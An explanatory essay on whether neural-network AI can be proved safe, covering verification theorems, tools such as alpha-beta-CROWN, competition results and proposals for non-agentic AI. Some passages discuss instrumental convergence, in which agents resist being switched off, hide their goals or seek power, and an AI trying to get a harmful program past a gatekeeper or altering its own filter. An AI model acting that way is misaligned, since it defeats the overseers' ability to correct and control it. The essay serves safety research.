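# Proving neural-network AI safe, and non-agentic AI as an alternative design goal

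## What a safety proof and an AI agent are

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input the property covers. Engineers use it on software whose failure would be serious, and some researchers want to prove, before anyone switches on a powerful AI, that it will stay within safe limits. Others think such proofs are unachievable for systems built from neural networks. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure can certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* for instead building AI that explains and predicts but has no goals and takes no actions. The usual reply, which the essayist Gwern makes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that customers want work done, so systems that act will displace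 systems that only advise.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs other numbers. What it computes depends on its parameters, the numbers it multiplies by. Agarwal writes such a system as f_θ: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs and θ the list of parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, and a training procedure, not a programmer, sets their values. The procedure starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs on a large set of examples score well on some measure.

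The developers write the procedure and the measure, but nobody writes down what the finished function should do, and usually nobody could. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, gives the example of a network in a car that must not mistake a stop sign for a tree. To prove that it never will, someone first has to specify which grids of pixel values are stop signs. No one can state that rule, which is why engineers turned to a neural network. Testing the network on many photographs can't rule out the mistake either, because noise too faint for a person to see can be enough to make a network label a picture of a dog "ostrich".

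### Testing and proof

People can write down the rule for sorting a list of numbers. A tester can run a sorting program on sample lists and check the results, but there are 2^320 (about 10^96) possible lists of just ten 32-bit integers, so the samples can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Python and Android, and it runs on billions of devices. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the Java version correct and found a bug. TimSort cuts a list into sorted stretches, records their lengths, and merges stretches so that each length stays greater than the next two added together. The amount of memory it reserves for the record depends on that rule, but the program checked only the last few lengths. Given lengths of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, it merges 25 with 20 to make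 45, finds that 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and stops, although 120 is now less than 80 + 45. On a specially built list of 67,108,864 elements, these violations accumulate until the record outgrows its memory and the program crashes. Java's maintainers had seen this kind of crash before and had enlarged the reserved memory without fixing the cause.

A proof covers every list at once because it reasons about the program's text. For a simple sorter that places one element at a time, the prover shows that if the first k elements are in order before a step, the first k + 1 are in order after it. This holds whatever numbers the list contains, so any list is in order after the last step. Real sorters need far longer arguments of this kind. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, proved about 900 lines of fast Java code correct in roughly four person-months.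 The proof took a million steps, all but about 4,000 of them automatic. In the process, they found that the original program never finished on some lists that repeat a single value many times.

The specification, the precise mathematical statement of the property they proved, is eight lines long. It mainly requires that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that overwrote every entry with zero would count as a correct sorter. A proof covers only what the specification states. De Gouw and colleagues, for example, proved that their repaired TimSort never crashes, but not that it sorts. Assumptions limit a proof too. Beckert and colleagues assume that the computer does not run out of memory, and their proof covers lists of up to 2^31 − 256 entries, close to the longest that Java allows.

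No one has to read a million proof steps, because the prover can produce a certificate, a proof object that a small trusted program can check regardless of who or what found it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model can therefore write the proof, and that it does no harm if the model invents nonsense, since the checking program rejects any invalid step.

### What a guarantee can promise

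A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it never rejects a safe one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters, n. If the time grows as n^2, for example, the checker takes four times as long when the number of parameters doubles. A checker whose time grows as 2^n is not tractable, because each added parameter doubles the time, so the checker soon becomes useless as networks grow.

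It is easy to make a checker fast, sound or complete if one gives up another of these properties. A checker that approves everything is fast and complete, and one that rejects everything is fast and sound, but both are useless. Trying every input is sound and complete if the number of inputs is finite, but it would take far too long. Theorems about neural networks limit how far a tool can combine all three properties, so designers choose what to give up. For safety they usually give up completeness, because a wrongful rejection costs money and a wrongful approval may kill people. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a complete tool always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may fail to find a proof that exists but can handle much larger networks, and any proof it does find holds.

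Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest is a proof for all inputs, like the sorter's, and a weaker one is a proof for a bounded set of inputs. An engineer might prove that a network gives the label "stop sign" to every image that differs from one particular photograph by at most one per cent in the brightness of any pixel. This proof is just as rigorous as the sorter's, but it doesn't extend to other photographs. Agarwal remarks that ensuring that the bounded set covers the inputs the system will meet in use is harder than the verification itself.

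The weakest kind of assurance is a bound on the probability of failure, which testing can supply. If 3,000 randomly drawn inputs all pass, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. This holds only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use, and an attacker searching for an input that fails does not draw at random. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure, which is trivial for a sorter but not for a system meant to be "aligned with human interests". Agarwal points out that present safety evaluations all give this statistical kind of assurance, and that they judge systems by proxies whose distance from the real aim nobody can bound by proof.

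### Agents

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. The first is ability, which means knowledge and the capacity to reason with it. The second is affordances, their term for the means of acting. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have no affordances. The third is goals. They count a system as having goals if it prefers one state of the world to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

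| System | Ability | Means of acting | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Displays a number | None |
| Navigation app | Planning routes | Displays a route, which the driver may ignore | None beyond ranking routes by a fixed formula |
| Chatbot | Broad | Text that people read and may act on | Some, from its training and from each request |
| Coding agent | Broad, strongest in software | Writes and runs programs | Completing the task it has received |
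| Self-driving car | Driving | Moves a vehicle on public roads | Reaching the destination safely and on time |

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain what he called a tool, in a text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool works out which action would score best and then shows its reasoning to a person. An agent can do the same calculation, but it then takes the action itself. In the older literature, an oracle is AI that only answers questions.

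A coding agent works in a loop. It writes a script, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, and it can install software it needs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) attributes coding agents' versatility to this loop, since most other agents can use only the fixed tools a developer has given them.

It is less clear whether a chatbot is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, 2 for both autonomy and power to affect its surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools gets 3 for both, and a Waymo robotaxi gets 4. For generality, the two language models get 3 and the robotaxi gets only 2, so a system can be high on one dimension of agency and low on another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws a firmer line,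 placing a plain chatbot below the minimum for an agent and a tool-using coding agent above it. The disagreement matters for anyone who proposes to forbid or avoid "agents", because chatbots, the most widely used AI product, are a borderline case.

The same network can drive a chatbot or an agent, depending on the scaffold around it. A scaffold is ordinary, readable code that controls when the model is called and what happens to its answers. The system is a chatbot if the scaffold prints the answer on a screen, and an agent if the scaffold runs the answer as a command and feeds the result back to the model.

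### Learning to predict and learning from reward

An AI can acquire goals through training, and the case for non-agentic AI depends on a difference between two training methods. Language models are first trained to predict how a text continues. Suppose that a certain sentence continues with "yes" in 70 per cent of the texts and with "no" in the rest. The training procedure penalises the network by −log of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If the network gives "yes" the probability q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = 0.7, the true frequency. The network's predictions cannot alter the texts, because the texts already exist.

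In reinforcement learning, a system observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training reinforces behaviour that led to higher rewards, so over many rounds the system comes to act in ways that make the total large. If the reward is 1 when a human rater likes the answer and 0 otherwise, and raters like "yes" more often than "no", the best policy is to answer "yes" every time, whatever the texts show. When the reward arrives only at the end of a long task, training reinforces steps because of what they lead to. The system thereby learns to plan, and by Bengio and colleagues' test it now has a preference about outcomes.

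Today's chatbots are first trained to predict text, then tuned, in part by reinforcement learning from human ratings. Leaving out the reinforcement learning would not make a model safe in every use. Bengio and colleagues concede that a scaffold can prompt a pure predictor for what a person with a given goal would do next, then carry out the answer. They intend their proposed system, the Scientist AI, to predict what is true about the world instead of what people would write.

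### Why agency worries people

The argument that agency is dangerous applies to almost any goal and does not assume malice. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, has resources, and is free from interference, so an agent that reasons well about means has reason to want these things whatever else it wants. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent fetching coffee needs to survive only until the errand is done, but an agent with large, long-lasting aims would have larger and longer-lasting subgoals. People can interfere with an agent by switching it off or changing its goals, so an agent too weak to resist them openly would have a reason to hide its goals.

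In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random. As a simple example in the same spirit, suppose there are ten possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Being switched off leads to one of them and staying on leaves the other nine open, so the agent has a nine in ten chance of doing better by staying on. But if one choice leaves outcomes A and B open and the other leaves C and D, counting options doesn't predict which the agent will choose. Tarsney proves that any notion of power that most goals would favour leaves some choices unranked in this way. He concludes that the thesis that agents pursue power by default contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

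Critics dispute that an agent must seek power just because power is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that power might help an agent reach many goals, but argues that agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest to one. Most people, for example, do not rob banks, even though money is useful for nearly everything. Developers also try to train in good goals rather than drawing them at random. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs the further premise that nobody can be confident before release that training has removed the tendency to seek power. Tarsney, who defends the core of the thesis, thinks it is unclear whether this will be a hard problem.

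## Theorems on what can be decided about a neural network

Nobody knows why each step of a trained network's computation works, as a programmer does for a sorting program, so a verifier has to work from the network's parameters. Several theorems limit what any verifier can determine from them. These theorems rest on different assumptions, and much of the dispute comes from applying a theorem to systems it does not cover.

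### Why small networks are already hard to check

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and standard methods quickly find whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But n units can have up to 2^n on/off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each has only 300 ReLUs, but that allows up to 2^300 patterns (about 10^90), far too many to check one by one.

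A clever method can skip most of the patterns on many networks, but Katz and colleagues proved that no method is fast on all networks unless P = NP. They considered linear properties, which limit inputs and outputs by simple inequalities. For example, a property might require the network to advise that the course is clear whenever the other aircraft is at least a certain distance away. Deciding whether any input violates such a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here one run of the network confirms a violation. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

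The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, one must set some switches to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that a list of conditions all hold, each of the form "a or b or not c". One ReLU can evaluate such a condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three terms a, b and 1 − c is 1, the maximum is 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0. The network adds the results for m conditions, and the total can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier that could determine whether the total can reach m would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

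Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to exclude values such as one half. Katz and colleagues add extra units to do this, but at one half these units output 0, which the accompanying constraint allows. The theorem still holds, because the proof is easily fixed by requiring that x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0, which between 0 and 1 is true only at the two ends.

Every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely an input on which it goes wrong. Because deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, every safe network has a short proof of safety only if NP equals coNP, which most specialists doubt. If they are right, some safe networks have no proof of safety short enough to write down, however good AI becomes at finding proofs.

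These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof were built to encode puzzles, and training may produce networks that are much easier to check. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

### Programs that no checker can settle

A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always finishes, but a general program may run forever. This makes some questions about programs undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether a program ever stops is one such question. Suppose a checker could always tell. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the verdict is "stops", and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists.

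Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

1. Take a property that a program which runs forever in silence lacks. (If the silent program has it, take the opposite property.) Pick some program Q that has the property.
2. For any program M, write a new program that first runs M silently and then, if M ever stops, behaves exactly like Q.
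3. If M stops, the new program has the property. If M never stops, the new program stays silent forever and lacks it.
4. A checker for the property would therefore reveal whether M stops, and no checker can do that for every M.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) replace Q in this construction with a routine that harms people, and conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their definition of containment requires a strategy that stops the AI whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. A strategy that also blocks some harmless actions fails this definition even if it keeps everyone safe. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input. Their proof shows that no single checker is right about all programs, which leaves open whether people can contain a particular one.

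A checker that sometimes gives no verdict might still be useful. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks which verdicts checkable evidence can support. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper enforces the rule "never open the safe". Watching a program for long enough reveals any violation, but no set of checkable rules clears every safe program. For example, one short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved it. If the rule is instead that a published report must not depend on a secret, no checkable evidence can identify some of the compliant programs or some of the violators.

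Adding rules to a checker that never approves an unsafe program can't make it approve every safe one. For any such checker, someone can write a program that searches for the checker's approval of the program itself, opens the safe if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. If the checker approved this program, the program would open the safe and the approval would be wrong. The checker therefore never approves it, so the program never opens the safe and is a safe program that the checker fails to approve. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs against four simple checkers, and each took fewer than 1,000 characters on top of the checker's own code.

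### What changes when the machine is finite

Rice's theorem applies to architectures that can run any program, which requires unlimited memory. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not of this kind, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. In principle, someone could run such a model on every possible input, but there are too many to do this in practice. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

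There might be a much better method than trying every text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) investigated this for transformer encoders, which read a text and return a number and are related to the networks in chatbots. They asked whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. If 1 stands for a forbidden output, a sound and complete verifier has to answer at least this question.

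| System | Does any input lead to a given output? |
|---|---|
| ReLU network, linear limits on the input | NP-complete |
| Encoder, texts up to a set length | NP-complete, measured against that length |
| Encoder, numbers of fixed size, texts of any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Encoder, numbers of unlimited precision, texts of any length | Undecidable |

NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, so even checking one can take exponential time. No tractable method solves a NEXPTIME-hard problem, and this is proven without assuming that P and NP differ. Finite precision thus makes an otherwise impossible task possible, but it remains intractable in the worst case.

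Agents bring back the problem of programs that never stop. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a scaffold can call a model repeatedly, so the loop may never end even if each call does. They propose a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps.

The counter makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that answering it can still take a long time. Suppose that programs may run for T steps and that a checker always predicts correctly whether a program will open the safe in that time. A program could then run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well within T steps, the program would have time to do this, and the prediction would be wrong. An always-correct checker therefore needs roughly T steps on some programs. In the worst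 case, checking the code in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

Programs like this seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest, with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent, and a 128-step test missed none. But random instructions are a poor model of the code that an AI would write, and an AI trying to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper is the adversary in the theorem.

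### Testing the trilemma

Agarwal combines such results into a trilemma, which states that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. One part of the argument, the "semantic barrier", uses the theorems above. A sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable because it has to solve an NP-hard problem for feedforward networks and an undecidable one for architectures that can run any program. The other part, the "statistical barrier", is that a tractable verifier has time to try only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will behave well on all of them.

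Agarwal illustrates both barriers with a simple classifier. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 behave differently only when x lies between the two thresholds. A tester who tries n inputs leaves at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more. If the limit for θ falls in the middle of that gap, the tester cannot tell aligned from misaligned classifiers whose thresholds lie in the gap, and must reject them all to stay sound. The tester then wrongly rejects every classifier whose threshold lies in the half of the gap below the limit, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

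This is correct for a tester, but by Agarwal's definition a verifier receives the system itself, which here is a single number. A verifier that compares θ with 0.05 is sound and complete, and needs only that one comparison. The sorter's proof likewise covers every list without running the program on any of them. A limit on how many inputs a verifier can try therefore does not restrict one that reasons about the parameters.

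The two barriers are therefore not independent, although Agarwal claims they are and argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. If P = NP, a fast method exists that decides from a ReLU network's weights whether a linear property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. For such properties, that method would be sound, complete and tractable.

The trilemma still holds, because it needs only the semantic barrier. If no sound and complete verifier is tractable, no verifier has all three properties. For feedforward networks, that intractability depends on P and NP being different, which is believed but unproved.

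The semantic barrier is also narrower than Agarwal suggests. The paper applies it to any non-trivial alignment property, as Rice's theorem allows for general programs. For feedforward networks, Katz and colleagues proved only that verification is hard when the verifier must handle every linear property. A single run can check some non-trivial properties, such as whether a network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. Agarwal's assumptions exclude properties that finitely many inputs can settle, but this does not prove that the remaining properties are hard to verify.

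An experiment in the paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, then tried to verify it by interval bound propagation. This method passes ranges of values through the network to calculate an output range, which is reliable but often far too wide. It certified parts of the input square covering up to 49 per cent of the area, but could not certify the whole square. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts. But interval propagation uses the network's weights and tests no inputs, so a limit on the number of inputs cannot explain the failure.

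This network is easy to verify exactly. With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value lies at a corner of a piece, and a laptop can check them all in a moment. The experiment shows that one fast method is imprecise.

### Designing a system so that a proof is possible

The undecidability theorems apply to checkers that must be right about every program, but a designer needs a proof about only one system and can choose which system to build. Advocates of provable safety give this answer to the halting problem. They propose designing AI systems from the start so that people can prove them safe, rather than verifying arbitrary software.

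A programmable calculator with enough memory can run any program, so Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for everything a user might load onto it. Engineers can still prove that a particular calculator adds correctly. If they cannot, the design is probably poorly organized, and they can choose a better one. Similarly, the sorter in the previous section is written in Java, a language in which people can also write undecidable puzzles.

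A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved for particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Turing machines, the minimal computers of Turing's theory, with only five working states. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 of these machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof.

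Melo and colleagues turn the reply into a design method. The designer starts with components that provably have the desired property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. These rules yield infinitely many systems, all of which have the property. For example, a network trained to return a probability might still return 1.3. If a final step replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1, the result is between 0 and 1 whatever the network returns.

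A more ambitious version adds a judge program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output it accepts. If the network and the judge always finish running, the combined system never emits an output that the judge would reject. The proof takes two lines and works for a network of any size. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, all the difficulty is now in writing the judge, because someone has to define which outputs are acceptable.

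This approach gives up completeness. Pérez-Acle argues that this is acceptable for a gatekeeper, which needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may admit or reject any other safe program. Similarly, when the Linux kernel loads small extension programs, its verifier rejects every program that it cannot prove safe.

However, a crude list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle enumerated all machine models of a certain type with three, four and five states and admitted only those that do not contain the forbidden action. This rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

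Alfonseca and colleagues argue that methods for restricted classes of programs are of no use for superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must be written in a language that can express any program and must take the state of the world as its input. The argument about language is weak, as the Java sorter shows, but the one about the world is much stronger, because proving that an AI does no harm requires a mathematical definition of harm.

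Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises a different objection, directed partly at Melo and colleagues. Even if someone verifies a finite system, an AI that rewrites its own code soon becomes a different one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every self-modifying program whether its next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita also cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can list all the statements true of every finite structure, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe.

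Both theorems are again about every case, and the conclusion is too strong. The filter keeps its guarantee however the network behind it changes, as long as the network still finishes running and cannot alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita regards such shields as sacrificing generality or something else that matters. That is fair, but advocates of provable design are offering to make this kind of sacrifice. The condition that the network cannot alter the filter matters a great deal when the network is a capable agent with access to its own code.

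### Whether training can produce such a system

Neural networks are hard to design with provable properties, because nobody chooses their parameters to make proofs easy. A more modest hope is that good training produces networks that are accurate and stable, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, prove that for some problems, stable and accurate networks exist but cannot be computed. They study inverse problems, which involve reconstructing something from too few measurements, such as an image from a limited number of MRI signals. A common approach is to look for the simplest image that fits the measurements.

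No algorithm can solve the following problem for every input, even though a solution always exists. Given positive numbers a and b, the problem is to find x and y such that ax + by = 1 and |x| + |y| is as small as possible. If a is larger than b, the solution is x = 1/a and y = 0. If b is larger, it is x = 0 and y = 1/b. Suppose that a and b both equal 1, and that a computer can read any finite number of their digits before it must answer. Other values of a and b match 1 on every digit it has read and differ only later, some with a slightly larger and some with b slightly larger. The computer gives the same answer for all of them, but the solution is close to (1, 0) when a is larger and close to (0, 1) when b is larger, so no single answer is close to correct for all of them.

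Colbrook and colleagues show how sharp the limit can be. For any whole number K greater than 2, there are problems with the following features:

- No training algorithm, even one that uses randomness, produces a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a limited number of examples, which may be as small as one likes.

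These are specially chosen classes of problems, and the theorem requires success on every member. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* also gives an algorithm that constructs stable and accurate networks, called FIRENETs, under conditions typical of MRI. Their layers carry out the steps of a known optimisation method, so a proof about the method is also a proof about the network. Stability is of little use without accuracy. Another network in the paper, trained on images of ellipses, was quite stable, but when the researchers added a kind of detail absent from its training data, the network almost erased it.

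*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar result for classification. For many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, ask whether digital computers can meet legal demands for trustworthy AI. They take trustworthy to mean that an algorithm can solve the problem to any desired accuracy with a known margin of error. Classification of real numbers fails this test because a computer using finitely many digits of a number cannot always determine which side of a boundary the number is on. Learning also fails the test because no algorithm can recover every real-valued network from examples of its behaviour.

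Both failures disappear if all numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do in real computers. Boche and colleagues add that no algorithm can always determine which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem, so the difficulty returns when physical quantities are converted into digital ones. They rightly describe their notion of trustworthiness as rather strict, since most engineers would accept a classifier that leaves cases undecided when they are almost exactly on the boundary.

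These theorems rule out training procedures that guarantee an accurate and stable network for every problem of certain kinds. They don't rule out verifying a network after training, when it is a finite object with known parameters. The designers of FIRENETs could prove their networks stable because they already knew a method for reconstructing images and built it into the layers. Nobody knows such a method for recognising stop signs or holding a conversation. Engineers can still put a verified filter around a trained network, or check how much a verifier can prove about the network and retrain it if that is too little.

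## What verification tools have proved about real networks

Nearly every program that proves properties of trained networks combines two techniques. It splits the problem into cases, and it computes bounds on what the network can output in each case. Both work on a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. The simplest attempt uses intervals. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the highest value of the first ReLU with the lowest value of the second, and no single x produces both.

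### Splitting into cases

The exact range comes from treating each on/off pattern separately.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | x |
| 1 to 2 | on | on | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

The fourth pattern, with the first ReLU off and the second on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. So f ranges from 0 to 1 and never exceeds 1.5.

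Tools usually look for an input that violates the property, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. The tool writes the network and the negation of the property, here f(x) > 1.5, as one list of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, delays splitting each ReLU into its two cases. It first ignores the rule that ties each ReLU's output to its input and solves the remaining linear problem with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints. It then repairs the ReLUs that break the rule, one at a time, and splits a ReLU only if it keeps needing repair. Its successor, Marabou, handles more kinds of network and can spread the cases over several processors. Both tools are sound and complete,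 but their running time can grow exponentially, as expected from the theorems in the previous section.

### Bounds with branching

Better bounds make many of the splits unnecessary. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a method that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input h of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

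for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line for the first ReLU is 2(x + 1)/3 and the lower line for the second is α(x − 1), which gives

f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1)

With α = 2/3 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 4/3 for every x. That is below 1.5, so the proof is complete without any splitting. Intervals fail here because, unlike the lines, they don't depend on x.

No choice of α gives a bound below 4/3, so proving that f(x) ≤ 1.2 takes one split. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs are off and f(x) = 0. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU equals x, and the lower line with α = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. This proof uses two cases instead of the three in the table. On a large network, bounds can reduce the number of cases enormously, because a good bound can settle a case before the tool has fixed most of the ReLUs in it.

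Alpha-beta-CROWN, a tool developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, does this on a graphics processor, handling many cases at once. It adjusts the slopes α throughout the network to tighten the bound, and splits the problem into further cases where the bound is still too loose. The "beta" stands for further adjustable numbers that carry the conditions of a split, such as x ≥ 0, into the bounds. With splitting, the method eventually settles any question of this kind about a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors, but it may take exponential time. Agarwal classes the tool as fast and sound but incomplete, which is true only of the bounds without splitting.

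### The collision-avoidance networks

The drone networks that Katz and colleagues studied belong to a system called ACAS Xu and have been the field's standard test ever since. There are 45 of them, each with six layers of ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

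Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and six on a single network gives 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 contest between verification tools, each question had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools answered all 186. Alpha-beta-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain, but the method also matters, since a deliberately simple entrant that computes bounds without branching proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

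The other 47 properties, a quarter of the total, are false. For each one, the tools found a situation in which a network breaks the rule engineers had written for it.

These rules are unusually meaningful for neural-network verification because the five inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe a dangerous situation directly and ask for a proof that covers all of it, which is much harder when the inputs are pixels or words.

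### The 2026 competition

The main track of the competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the questions (94 per cent) by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Each tool ran on one rented machine, and in most groups of questions the time limits added up to six hours or less. The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 groups.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
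|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for collision advice | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Rewordings keep their class | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Small changes keep the label | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes keep the label | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes keep the label | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
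| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes keep the label | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In other groups of problems, the tools had to check whether a drone controller is stable, whether a network's predictions for a power grid nearly satisfy the grid's physical limits, and whether a database network's estimate rises when its input does. One group consisted of logic puzzles turned into networks, as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, each of which had at most 100 switches. The theorem concerns how the solving time grows with puzzle size, so it doesn't rule out solving puzzles this small.

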